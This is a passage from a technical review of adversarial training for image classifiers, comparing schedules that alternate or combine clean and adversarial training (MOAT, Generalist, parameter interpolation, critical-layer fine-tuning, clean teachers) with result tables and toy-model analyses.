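Alternation has a much larger and more predictable effect on batch normalisation. Each batch contains only one kind of image, so during training the layers normalise each kind with its own statistics. This avoids the pooled statistics that Xie and Yuille blamed for the weakness of mixed training, without needing separate normalisation layers.

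The difficulty comes at test time, when the network uses running averages. After each training batch, a layer updates its running mean by

$$\mu_R\leftarrow(1-m)\,\mu_R+m\,\mu_B$$

where $\mu_B$ is the batch mean and $m$ is the momentum, commonly 0.1. It updates the running measure of spread in the same way. *DisCoPatch* (2025), which uses batch statistics to detect unusual images, notes that evaluation mode fixes the running values at those from training.

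With a momentum of 0.1, each batch multiplies the weight of all earlier batches by 0.9. After an epoch of 391 batches, the batches before that epoch have a combined weight of $0.9^{391}$, or about $10^{-18}$. Even a block of 44 batches, roughly a ninth of an epoch, reduces the combined weight of earlier batches to 1%. The last block therefore determines the statistics used at test time.

The same toy model applies here, with the momentum in place of the learning rate. If a feature has mean 0 on clean images and mean 1 on adversarial ones, its running mean moves between 0.474 and 0.526 with single-batch blocks, and between almost 0 and almost 1 with whole epochs. The momentum usually stays at 0.1 when the learning rate drops, so late in a run the parameters may hardly change from one epoch to the next while the running averages still move almost the full distance between the clean and adversarial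 means. Two checkpoints one epoch apart could then have nearly the same parameters but very different accuracies.

How much this matters depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a network with separate statistics for clean and adversarial images but a shared scale and shift, an arrangement that alternation also produces during training. The network was about equally robust with either set of statistics at a limit of 8/255, but at 16/255 it kept some robustness only with the adversarial set. It saw both kinds of image at every update, so an alternating schedule might give different results.

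The remedy is to re-estimate the statistics after training. The program holds the learned parameters fixed, clears the running averages, passes training batches through the network and averages their statistics with equal weight. "On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training" re-estimated the statistics this way on training data to evaluate networks whose parameters lay on a path between two trained models. Re-estimation with clean images needs only forward passes and takes less time than a clean epoch, but using adversarial images also requires running the attack.

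A developer can then choose clean images, adversarial images or a mixture, instead of relying on whatever the last block used, and compare the results on validation data. Every reported accuracy has to come from the same choice, because otherwise the figures describe two different models, as they do for the two paths of a network with separate normalisation layers. The test attack must also run against the network with its final statistics, because changing them changes the gradients. Networks with layer or group normalisation do not have this problem because they keep no running averages.

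The running averages may also be why Kurakin and colleagues advised putting both clean and adversarial images in each batch. If so, re-estimating the averages might make alternation workable.

### Alternating whole epochs

*Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2021) introduces MOAT, which alternates whole epochs to prevent catastrophic overfitting. In this failure, which often affects training with single-step attacks, accuracy under the single-step attack stays high while accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to almost zero. In one of the paper's CIFAR-10 runs, the collapse came at epoch 19. Training with a two-step attack avoided it, but required three forward and backward computations per image in each epoch instead of two.

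MOAT spreads this cost over a cycle of three epochs:

1. In the clean epoch, the program blends pairs of images and their labels in random proportions, a technique called mixup.
2. In the single-step epoch, it trains on examples from a one-step attack with a random start.
3. In the multi-step epoch, it trains on PGD examples with $K$ steps.

The three epochs need 1, 2 and $K+1$ computations per image, so the average is $(K+4)/3$. With $K=2$ this is 2, the same as for single-step training. With $K=5$ it is 3, the same as for two-step PGD. In an improved version, $K$ is 2, 5 and 8 in successive thirds of the run, which gives the same average as a constant $K=5$.

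The researchers trained a variant of ResNet-18 with perturbations limited to 8/255. Training lasted either 200 epochs, with three sharp drops in the learning rate, or 60 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Data and length of run | Two-step PGD | Seven-step PGD | MOAT, $K=5$ | MOAT, $K$ rising from 2 to 8 |
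|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 200 epochs | 85.96% / 33.61% | 83.35% / 37.89% | 86.81% / 35.53% | 86.76% / 36.19% |
| CIFAR-10, 60 epochs | 87.72% / 41.87% | 84.76% / 46.88% | 86.23% / 43.71% | 84.79% / 45.68% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 epochs | 57.97% / 14.42% | 55.66% / 17.04% | 61.19% / 15.07% | 61.51% / 15.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 60 epochs | 62.14% / 20.40% | 58.88% / 23.40% | 62.64% / 21.69% | 61.47% / 23.28% |

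Two-step PGD and both versions of MOAT took about the same time, roughly 600 minutes for 200 epochs and 180 minutes for 60. MOAT with $K=5$ was 0.7 to 1.9 points more accurate under AutoAttack than two-step PGD. Its clean accuracy was higher in three of the four comparisons and 1.5 points lower in the other. The version with rising $K$ took about 40% as long as seven-step PGD. Its accuracy was 0.1 to 1.7 points lower under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy was equal or up to 5.9 points higher.

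Alternation also prevented the collapse. Training on single-step examples with a random start ended at 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack in every setting. MOAT with $K=2$ took about as long and reached 32.57% on CIFAR-10 after 200 epochs and 41.36% after 60. The multi-step epochs are probably the reason, since two-step PGD alone also avoids the collapse. But the clean epochs may also help by interrupting the single-step training, and Wang and colleagues do not report a cycle without the multi-step epoch.

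The gains over PGD are harder to attribute to alternation because only MOAT used mixup. When the researchers replaced the blended images with ordinary clean ones, robust accuracy fell under every attack they tried. Cutmix, another way of blending images, did about as well as mixup. They conclude that a more accurate model after the clean epoch leads to stronger adversarial examples in the following epochs. But mixup may simply reduce overfitting. A PGD baseline with mixup would help decide between the two explanations.

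Robust overfitting particularly affects the long runs. Seven-step PGD reached 46.88% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 after 60 epochs but only 37.89% after 200, although the learning-rate schedules also differed. The best 200-epoch MOAT run took 619 minutes and reached 36.19%, while the 60-epoch PGD run took 464 minutes and scored over ten points higher. The 60-epoch results are therefore the better guide. Compared with two-step PGD at 60 epochs, MOAT with $K=5$ lost 1.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it improved both on CIFAR-100.

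Wang and colleagues did not vary the block length or the order of the epochs. They describe training as ending with a multi-step epoch, which suits a model meant to be robust. The 60-epoch run ends this way, but the 200-epoch run would end with a single-step epoch if their pseudocode were followed literally, because 200 is not a multiple of three.

### Alternating batches

Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, alternate individual updates, making two clean updates and then one adversarial update. The clean updates use the whole training set, and the adversarial ones use only the 30% to 40% of images that seem easiest to attack. To find these, they add random noise and thin grid lines to each image and check whether the predicted class changes. They repeat the selection every four epochs because the set of vulnerable images changes as the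 model learns.

The table compares full adversarial training with this schedule. The figures are averages over four runs, and an ImageNet image counts as correct if the true class is among the model's top five predictions.

| Data, training method and limit | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign method, 0.3 | 97.71% → 98.71% | 37.9 → 10.8 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method, 4/255 | 86.10% → 85.46% | 49.7 → 25.1 hours |
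| ImageNet, "free" adversarial training, 2/255 | 83.52% → 81.84% | 64.1 → 53.5 hours |

Free adversarial training, the method in the last row, saves time by using one gradient computation to update both the parameters and the perturbation.

The schedule clearly saved time, but the accuracies do not establish that the models are robust, because Gupta and Narayan do not report a test under a long PGD attack or AutoAttack. This is a serious gap for models trained on single-step examples. In the MOAT experiments, a CIFAR-10 network trained on such examples scored 93.55% under the fast gradient sign method at 8/255 and 0.07% under 50-step PGD. Gupta and Narayan also do not list the clean accuracy of the alternated models, only that of a model with no adversarial training, for example 97.50% on CIFAR-10.

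Alternation alone does not explain the savings, either. A single-step attack doubles the computation in an update, so replacing two of every three adversarial updates with clean ones should make training 1.5 times as fast. The reported speedup was 1.98 times on CIFAR-10 and 3.52 times on MNIST. Gupta and Narayan state that training with the fast gradient sign method takes eight to nine times as long as clean training, which is far more than the computation should require. When they varied the ratio on CIFAR-10, more clean updates reduced both training time and robust accuracy, and they judged two clean updates per adversarial update the best compromise. Because the adversarial updates used selected images, this experiment tested the schedule and the selection together.

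None of these experiments compares alternation with mixed batches using the same amount of compute. Wang and colleagues compare MOAT with training on adversarial examples alone, and Gupta and Narayan do the same with their schedule. It is therefore an open question whether alternating epochs gives a better model than using the same total numbers of clean and adversarial images in mixed batches.

### Alternating between attacks

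Some related schedules alternate between kinds of adversarial examples, with no clean blocks. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) inserts a few batches of PGD examples into single-step training whenever catastrophic overfitting sets in, and the model quickly becomes robust again. This suggests that single-step training can succeed if the model can recover from each collapse, and that a short, well-timed block can be enough. A schedule with fixed blocks, like MOAT's, spends time on multi-step attacks even when they are unnecessary.

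*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (2020) spreads an iterative attack over several epochs. In each epoch, the program takes one attack step from the altered image it saved in the previous epoch. After a set number of epochs, it starts again from the original images, so the examples become stronger over a few epochs and then weak again. Each epoch requires only the computation of a single-step attack.

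Alternation can also help when two kinds of adversarial example do not fit into one batch. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) describes a classifier that recognises domain names generated by malware. Some of its training attacks change the numerical vectors that represent a name inside the network, and others produce altered names. Training switches at random between batches of the two kinds. Validation loss tended to rise in the first epochs of adversarial training before it fell, so a rule that stopped training when this loss rose ended the runs too early. Such a rule could fail in the same way after each switch in a schedule that alternates clean and adversarial training.

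### Periodic adversarial scheduling

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* uses periodic adversarial scheduling, which returns the perturbation limit to zero and resets the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150 of a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run. The training program saves the model at the end of each of the three periods, and the final classifier is an ensemble that combines the predictions of the three saved models.

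Within a period of $D$ epochs, the limit at epoch $d$ follows one of two curves, cut off at the target of 8/255:

$$\epsilon_{\text{lin}}(d)=\frac{16}{255}\cdot\frac{d}{D},\qquad \epsilon_{\text{cos}}(d)=\frac{8}{255}\Big(1-\cos\frac{\pi d}{D}\Big)$$

The linear and cosine limits both reach the target halfway through each period, at epochs 50, 125 and 175. A quarter of the way through a period, the linear limit is 4/255 and the cosine limit is about 2.3/255. The linear limit averages 6/255 over the whole run, so the model spends little time training on nearly clean images. The schedule doesn't reduce attack computation, because PGD takes just as long with a small limit.

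The limit starts small because large perturbations slow down early training. With a large limit, the gradients in the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR-10 were small and the network stayed near its random starting point. Gradually raising the learning rate did not have the same benefit in the researchers' MNIST tests. The reason for starting small applies fully only to the first period, because later periods start from a trained network.

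The published results include runs that keep the limit constant but still reset the learning rate and use an ensemble, so the effect of changing the limit can be separated from the rest. The last column gives the lower of the accuracies under two versions of APGD, each with 100 steps and a limit of 8/255. VGG is an older type of convolutional network.

| Network | Learning-rate resets and ensemble | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | APGD, 8/255 |
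|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | no | constant | 81.38% | 42.74% |
| ResNet-18 | no | cosine | 81.57% | 43.84% |
| ResNet-18 | no | linear | 81.45% | 44.31% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | constant | 79.00% | 49.02% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | cosine | 80.10% | 49.46% |
| ResNet-18 | yes | linear | 79.74% | 49.32% |
| VGG | no | constant | 71.75% | 41.35% |
| VGG | no | cosine | 74.94% | 41.12% |
| VGG | no | linear | 76.44% | 41.61% |
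| VGG | yes | constant | 71.67% | 43.44% |
| VGG | yes | cosine | 76.09% | 44.20% |
| VGG | yes | linear | 78.12% | 44.37% |

For ResNet-18, the full method with the cosine curve was 6.7 points more robust than ordinary adversarial training. The learning-rate resets and the ensemble gave 6.3 of those points with a constant perturbation limit. Resetting the limit as well added only 0.4 points, though it also recovered about one of the 2.4 points of clean accuracy lost through the other changes. The changing limit mattered more for VGG, where the linear curve added 0.9 points of robust accuracy and 6.5 points of clean accuracy to the run with resets and an ensemble. Most of that gain in clean accuracy does not depend on repeating the cycle, since a single rise from zero without resets added 4.7 points.

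The 6.7-point gain could come from the learning-rate resets, the ensemble or both, because every periodic run has the two together and the paper lists no scores for the individual saved models. The gain is therefore not evidence that a single model benefits from a periodic schedule. An ensemble of three networks can be more robust than any of its members, but it takes three times as much computation to classify an image. The resets could help by limiting robust overfitting, since each period has only a short phase at a low learning rate. Testing the three saved models individually would show how much of the gain remains in a single network.

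## Recovering clean accuracy by clean fine-tuning or weight averaging

Mixed batches and alternating blocks use clean and adversarial images to update the same parameters throughout training. Two other approaches separate the clean updates from the adversarial ones. A clean-last schedule completes adversarial training and then fine-tunes the network on clean images. Parallel training trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on adversarial images, and averages their parameters.

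### The cost of a final clean phase

The equal-curvature toy model, with its clean optimum at $\theta=0$ and its adversarial optimum at $\theta=1$, shows why a short clean phase can be worthwhile. If adversarial training has ended at $\theta=1$, moving to 0.9 lowers the clean loss by 0.095 and raises the adversarial loss by only 0.005. The tradeoff worsens with later steps. Moving from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the clean loss by 0.055 and raises the adversarial loss by 0.045.

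The same reasoning applies to any smooth losses near a minimum of the adversarial loss. For a small change $d$ in the parameters,

$$L_c(\theta+d)\approx L_c(\theta)+g_c\cdot d,\qquad L_a(\theta+d)\approx L_a(\theta)+\tfrac12\,d^{\top}H_a\,d$$

where $g_c$ is the clean gradient and $H_a$ the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial loss. The clean gain is proportional to the size of the change, and the adversarial cost to its square. Real networks do not end exactly at a minimum, because the gradient often remains substantial in adversarial training, so the first clean steps may cost more than this or may even help.

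The learning rate largely determines how quickly clean fine-tuning reduces robustness. After $n$ clean updates at rate $\alpha$, the toy model is at $\theta=(1-\alpha)^n$. It covers half the distance to the clean optimum in 7 updates at a rate of 0.1, but needs 693 updates, almost two CIFAR-10 epochs, at a rate of 0.001. The number of clean epochs alone is therefore a poor guide to how much robustness remains.

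Freezing layers can limit the loss of robustness. Suppose the frozen layers turn each image into a list of features $z$, and clean training changes only the final layer, which gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot z$. If an attack can move $z$ by at most a distance $\rho$, it can change the gap between the scores for "frog" and "truck" by at most

$$\lVert w_{\text{frog}}-w_{\text{truck}}\rVert\,\rho$$

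With a weight difference of length 2 and $\rho=0.5$, this limit is 1. An attack cannot get a frog classified as a truck if the frog's lead is 1.5, but it may succeed if the lead is 0.8. Freezing the earlier layers keeps the features stable, but the new final layer can still give large weights to the features that an attack moves most, because the clean loss does not penalise this. If the earlier layers also train on clean images, $\rho$ can grow.

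Good results on a new task do not show that a fine-tuned network is still robust. *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Salman and co-authors in which adversarial training improved later performance on other tasks, whether fine-tuning changed every layer or only the last. This suggests that adversarial training learns features that are useful for other tasks. But accuracy on ordinary images from the new task can rise while $\rho$ grows, so supporting a claim of robustness requires attacking the fine-tuned network.

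### Fine-tuning the least critical layer

Zhu and colleagues use clean fine-tuning to improve accuracy on the original task. Their method, robust critical fine-tuning or RiFT, changes only the layer that seems to matter least for robustness. It has three steps:

1. The program measures how much each layer matters for robustness and selects the one with the lowest score.
2. It freezes all other layers and fine-tunes the selected one on clean images.
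3. It tests points on the straight line between the old and new parameters, and keeps the one with the largest gain in clean accuracy that preserves robust accuracy.

The score for layer $i$, called module robust criticality, is the largest rise in adversarial loss $R$ from a limited change to that layer's weights:

$$\mathrm{MRC}_i=\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le 0.1\lVert\theta_i\rVert}R(\theta_i+\Delta)-R(\theta_i)$$

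An exact calculation would need a new attack for each change in the weights. To save time, the researchers attack the training images once with ten-step PGD and keep the resulting adversarial examples fixed. They then change one layer's weights by gradient ascent to raise the loss, keeping the change within 10% of the length of the original weights.

In a CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-18, fine-tuning improved clean accuracy whichever layer the researchers chose, but the network kept its robustness only when they chose the layer with the lowest criticality score, which was in the second of four stages. The most critical layer, in the last stage, had the worst trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. As the parameters moved in a straight line from their old values to their new ones, robust accuracy at first rose by about 0.3 points, or about 30 test images. This line search result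 is consistent with the toy model, in which the first part of the move towards the clean optimum reduces robustness the least.

Zhu and colleagues report that, across three networks and three data sets, RiFT raised both clean accuracy and accuracy on images from shifted distributions by about 1.5 points, with robust accuracy unchanged or slightly higher. On CIFAR-10, a clean accuracy gain of that size would close about a fifth of the average 7.59-point gap that Bunzel measured between robust and ordinary models. The improvement is modest, but RiFT can follow any form of adversarial training without repeating it.

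The paper also proves that the score is an upper bound on the rise in adversarial loss during fine-tuning. This follows from the definition, since no change within the limit can raise the loss more than the worst one. The guarantee is weaker in practice because gradient ascent may miss the worst change, and an attacker can compute new adversarial examples after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning objective also does not enforce the 10% limit and only penalizes large weights. The robustness test in the third step is therefore essential.

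### Training a clean and an adversarial learner in parallel

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Generalist*, train two networks with the same architecture, one on clean images and one on adversarial images. A third set of parameters, the global learner, holds a running average of the two. Each batch leads to three operations:

1. The clean learner, with parameters $\theta_n$, takes an update on the clean images.
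2. The adversarial learner, with parameters $\theta_r$, takes an update on ten-step PGD versions of the same images, with a limit of 8/255.
3. The program updates the global parameters by

$$\theta_g\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g+0.001\big(\gamma\theta_r+(1-\gamma)\theta_n\big)$$

From epoch 75 of a 120-epoch run, the program also copies $\theta_g$ into both learners every $c$ epochs. The final classifier is the global learner alone, so it is no larger than an ordinary network. Training takes as much computation as mixed batches that keep every clean image, which is 9% more than full adversarial training.

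Returning the learners to the same parameters matters because the average of two good networks can be useless. Suppose one network's first hidden unit detects edges and its second detects stripes, while another network has them in the opposite order. Both can give identical predictions, but averaging their parameters produces two units that each mix the two detectors. Learners that regularly restart from the same parameters are less likely to develop such mismatched units.

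The best setting in the experiments used $c=5$ and kept $\gamma$ at 1 until epoch 80, then lowered it linearly to 0 at epoch 120. While $\gamma$ is 1, the clean learner doesn't affect the average, and the first return at epoch 75 overwrites everything it has learned. The first 75 epochs thus amount to adversarial training with a running average. The clean learner's weight in the average grows from epoch 80 until the end. With 391 updates per epoch, its parameters from the last five epochs make up about 82% of the final average. With these settings, Generalist is close to a clean-last schedule with regular averaging.

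The table compares it with other methods on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255. TRADES combines a clean loss with a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for differences between the model's outputs on a clean image and its adversarial copy. WRN-32-10 is a wide ResNet.

| Method | ResNet-18: clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | WRN-32-10: clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
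| Clean training | 93.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 93.30% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 84.32% | 48.29% | 44.37% | 87.32% | 49.01% | 46.11% |
| Equal clean and adversarial losses | 87.84% | 44.51% | 40.06% | 89.27% | 48.95% | 44.81% |
| TRADES, $\lambda=6$ | 83.91% | 54.25% | 48.20% | 85.11% | 54.58% | 52.19% |
| TRADES, $\lambda=1$ | 87.88% | 45.58% | 40.32% | 87.20% | 51.33% | 49.81% |
| Generalist | 89.09% | 50.01% | 46.07% | 91.03% | 56.88% | 52.91% |

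With ResNet-18, Generalist was 4.8 points more accurate than PGD training on clean images and 1.7 points more accurate under AutoAttack. TRADES with $\lambda=6$ was 2.1 points more robust than Generalist but 5.2 points less accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-100, Generalist's clean accuracy was 2.9 points higher than that of PGD training, and their accuracy under AutoAttack was practically equal.

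Lowering the clean learner's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 shifted the balance towards robustness. Generalist then had 88.4% clean accuracy and 48.03% accuracy under AutoAttack, which made it almost as robust as TRADES with $\lambda=6$ and 4.5 points more accurate on clean images. When Wang and Wang adjusted TRADES to reach 89.91% clean accuracy, its accuracy under APGD fell to 30.20%. Generalist had 89.11% clean accuracy and 46.12% under APGD. It took 397 minutes to train, compared with 414 for TRADES.

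How Generalist compares with PGD training depends partly on the baseline. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set-up, and its PGD-trained ResNet-18 reached 84.28% accuracy on clean images and 46.33% under AutoAttack. Generalist is no more robust than that model, but its clean accuracy is still 4.8 points higher.

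Wang and Wang chose each method's best checkpoint using the test set. This may favour Generalist, because its average moves from the adversarial learner towards the clean one as $\gamma$ falls, so choosing a checkpoint also means choosing a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The PGD baseline also lacks a running average of its own parameters. Wang and Wang cite evidence that such averaging improves both accuracies, so some of Generalist's gain might be achievable without clean data.

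Wang and Wang's 40.06% for equal losses conflicts with the 7.03% that Zhang and colleagues measured under AutoAttack for ordinary mixed batches. Batch normalisation could explain the difference if Wang and Wang passed clean and adversarial images through the network in separate batches, since using separate normalisation statistics for the two alone raised Zhang and colleagues' figure to about 43%.

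Batch normalisation also complicates the averaging, because the mean of a feature in the averaged network may differ from the average of its means in the two learners. The Generalist algorithm specifies only how to average the parameters, so anyone who implements it must decide how to set the running statistics, for example by re-estimating them on training images.

### Averaging and minimising the summed loss

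Two networks can each be the best at their own task without their average being the best compromise. In the equal-curvature toy model, the midpoint happens to minimise the sum of the losses. Now let the adversarial loss have four times the curvature of the clean loss:

$$L_c(\theta)=\tfrac12\theta^2,\qquad L_a(\theta)=2(\theta-1)^2$$

The clean learner ends at 0 and the adversarial learner at 1, so their midpoint is 0.5. The summed loss is smallest where $\theta+4(\theta-1)=0$, which gives $\theta=0.8$.

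| $\theta$ | Clean loss | Adversarial loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (midpoint) | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.625 |
| 0.8 (joint optimum) | 0.320 | 0.080 | 0.400 |

The midpoint does not account for how steeply each loss rises away from its optimum. Giving the adversarial learner a weight of 0.8 would correct this here, but a network has many parameters with different curvatures. If a second parameter had equal curvature in both losses, its best weight would be 0.5, so no single $\gamma$ would be best for both.

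Regular exchange brings the average closer to the joint optimum. Suppose both learners start from a shared $\theta$, take $n$ updates at learning rate $\alpha$, and then restart from their plain average. Each keeps a fraction of its initial distance to its own optimum, $r_c=(1-\alpha)^n$ for the clean learner and $r_a=(1-4\alpha)^n$ for the adversarial one. The shared value settles at

$$\theta^*=\frac{1-r_a}{(1-r_c)+(1-r_a)}$$

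| Updates between exchanges | Shared value at $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.778 |
| 100 | 0.608 |
| 391 | 0.505 |

Exchanging after every update gives the joint optimum, and rare exchanges give the midpoint. In this model, longer intervals improve clean accuracy but reduce robustness, because the learner with the lower curvature has more time to move away.

Wang and Wang varied the interval between exchanges from 1 to 15 epochs on CIFAR-10. As the interval grew, clean accuracy rose to a peak and then fell, while robust accuracy fell and then roughly recovered. The initial changes match the toy model, but the later reversals do not, perhaps because networks that train apart for too long no longer average well, or because an interval of 15 epochs leaves few exchanges.

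The unequal-curvature example also contradicts a theorem in the paper. For convex losses between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the global learner's expected loss over both tasks. With probability at least $1-\delta$ and for any other parameters $\theta$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta_g)\le\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\theta)+\frac{R_T}{T}+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{T}\ln\frac1\delta}$$

The regret $R_T$ is how much each learner's total loss on its own task over $T$ rounds exceeds the lowest possible total. Halving both quadratics makes them satisfy the conditions on $[0,1]$. If each learner stays at its own optimum, the regret is zero, and the last term vanishes as $T$ grows. The midpoint should then be at least as good as any other value, but its mean loss is 0.156, higher than the 0.1 at $\theta=0.8$.

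The proof uses each learner's loss on its own task in place of its loss on a randomly drawn task. That step fails for specialists, which do well on one task because they ignore the other. The theorem therefore does not explain why Generalist works. It also assumes convex losses, and the losses of neural networks are not convex.

### Three learners and corrupted images

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to three learners. The third trains on adversarial examples in which the Euclidean length of the change is limited to 128/255, instead of the change to each colour value being limited. The paper also extends the theorem on expected loss to any number of learners, but the two-learner counterexample still applies.

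A second theorem concerns stability, meaning how much the loss on a test image can change if one training example is replaced by another. If learner $a$ has stability $\epsilon_a$ and weight $\gamma_a$, the global learner's stability satisfies

$$\epsilon_g\le\sum_a\gamma_a\epsilon_a+C\sum_a\gamma_a\lVert\theta_a-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\bar\theta$ is the previous global average and $C$ is a constant. With equal weights and stabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, the first term is 0.03. The second term grows with the square of each learner's distance from the previous average, which is a reason to exchange parameters before the learners drift far apart. Without a value for $C$, the bound cannot determine the best interval. It also limits only the sensitivity to the training data, so a stable model can still be inaccurate.

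The researchers tested intervals of one to seven epochs between exchanges for three learners. Exchanging every epoch lowered clean accuracy and robustness to perturbations of limited length, but raised robustness to the 8/255 attack. They chose five epochs as the best compromise.

The next table gives results for ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10-C at severity level 5. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as blur and altered brightness.

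| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 per value | AutoAttack, length 128/255 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 84.32% | 44.37% | 56.99% | 75.20% |
| Clean and 8/255 learners | 89.09% | 46.07% | 58.11% | 77.67% |
| Two adversarial learners | 86.94% | 46.24% | 65.09% | 76.41% |
| All three learners | 88.03% | 43.23% | 63.40% | 77.76% |

The three-learner model was 2.56 points more accurate on corrupted images than the PGD model. The clean and 8/255 learners together already reached 77.67%, so the third learner added only 0.09 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this last gain to more invariant features, but it is well within their stated variation of up to half a point.

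The higher accuracy on CIFAR-10-C probably comes more from better classification in general than from greater resistance to corruption. Adding a clean learner to PGD training raised accuracy by 4.8 points on clean images and 2.5 points on corrupted ones, so the gap between the two widened from 9.1 to 11.4 points.

The gains were smaller on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 and a perturbation limit of 4/255, combining clean and adversarial learners gave 65.48% clean accuracy and 35.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for adversarial training. Wang and colleagues doubled the number of epochs for this data set, so longer training may explain part of the difference unless the baseline was also trained for longer.

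### Interpolation between successive epochs

Weight averaging can also take place within a single adversarial run. In parameter interpolation adversarial training (PIAT), Liu and colleagues average the parameters after each epoch with those from before it, then continue training from the result:

$$\theta'_t=\lambda_t\,\theta'_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)\,\theta_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\frac{t+1}{t+10}$$

Because epoch $t$ starts from $\theta'_{t-1}$, averaging keeps a fraction $9/(t+10)$ of the epoch's movement, which is 82% after the first epoch, 15% after epoch 50 and 7% after epoch 120. This resembles a falling learning rate, except that the parameters can still move freely within each epoch.

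The method mainly aims to reduce oscillation and robust overfitting, and it uses no clean learner. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 dropped 4.97 points between its best and last checkpoints. With interpolation and an added penalty that aligns the outputs for clean and adversarial images, the drop was 0.83 points. The final model had 47.97% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 41.36% for PGD training, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 82.84% compared with 85.62%.

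Other experiments isolate the effect of interpolation, and the table shows results without it, then with it. The three vision transformers were pretrained on ImageNet, and all used an additional method that randomly masks attention gradients and perturbations.

| Data and network | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 86.87% → 85.56% | 48.77% → 52.80% | 47.78% → 48.35% |
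| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 59.30% → 60.09% | 28.13% → 34.46% | 23.99% → 29.47% |
| CIFAR-10, ConViT-B | 85.21% → 87.50% | 53.25% → 56.25% | 49.01% → 51.86% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 84.64% → 87.83% | 53.44% → 56.34% | 49.67% → 52.27% |
| CIFAR-10, DeiT-S | 83.08% → 83.22% | 52.28% → 53.55% | 47.92% → 49.31% |

On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy and gained 4.0 points under PGD, but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. The transformers improved on every measure, and two of them gained more than two points of clean accuracy. So averaging can sometimes recover clean accuracy without clean updates, which is another reason to compare Generalist with a weight-averaged adversarial baseline.

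The same rule could average clean and adversarial training within one network if epochs alternated between clean and adversarial data. Liu and colleagues did not test this, as all their epochs used adversarial examples.

### Clean models as teachers

A clean model can also serve as a "teacher" for an adversarial one. The teacher's predicted class probabilities replace or supplement the usual labels. For example, it might assign a picture of a frog 90% probability for "frog" and 6% for "cat", which gives more information than the label "frog" alone.

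Earlier studies disagreed about whether clean teachers help. Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, propose that this depends on network size. They compared five existing methods that use a clean teacher with PGD training on CIFAR-10. With a large WideResNet-34-10, accuracy under PGD rose by 1.4 to 3.8 points in all five methods, and clean accuracy rose in four. With a ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD fell by 0.9 to 5.9 points in all five, and clean accuracy fell in four.

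The pattern supports their explanation, but two network sizes are little evidence for a general rule. There were also exceptions, with one method lowering clean accuracy on the large network by 2.4 points and another raising it on the small one by 3.0 points. A stronger test would vary teacher and student sizes separately and include AutoAttack.

Zhou and Pei also offer a theory of what adversarial training fails to learn. Suppose each class has two identifying features, and 60% of its images contain both, 20% contain only the first, and 20% contain only the second. A network that has learned the first feature can always reduce its clean error by learning the second. In adversarial training, however, a newly learned feature is still easy to attack, so learning it can make previously correct predictions wrong.

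With the illustrative values in the paper, a network that relies on the first feature gives the correct class a probability of 0.525 under attack on images with both features. Once it starts to use the second, this falls to 0.214. On images with only the second feature, the probability rises from 0 to 0.198. The average change is

$$0.6\,(0.214-0.525)+0.2\,(0.198-0)\approx-0.147$$

so training has no incentive to learn the second feature. If that feature were as hard to attack as the first, the average change would be about +0.12. The obstacle is therefore the early stage of learning, and a model that begins with both features or receives suitable labels might get past it. The values are invented, so the calculation shows only that such an obstacle is possible.

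Zhou and Pei build on this idea. They start adversarial training from a clean-trained network, as in clean-first schedules, and keep a copy of that network as the teacher. They soften the teacher's probabilities by dividing its logits by a temperature. For example, if there are two classes and the logit for "frog" is 5 higher than the other, the probability of "frog" is 99.3% at temperature 1 and 73.1% at temperature 5.

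Their loss also penalizes differences between the student's outputs on clean and adversarial images, with weight $\beta$. On CIFAR-10, their model had 86.54% clean accuracy and 50.01% accuracy under AutoAttack without the penalty, and 83.45% and 51.87% with $\beta=6$. They list 83.92% and 43.77% for PGD training, and 88.10% and 45.99% for Generalist. Training with the teacher thus gave a more robust model than Generalist, but with lower clean accuracy.

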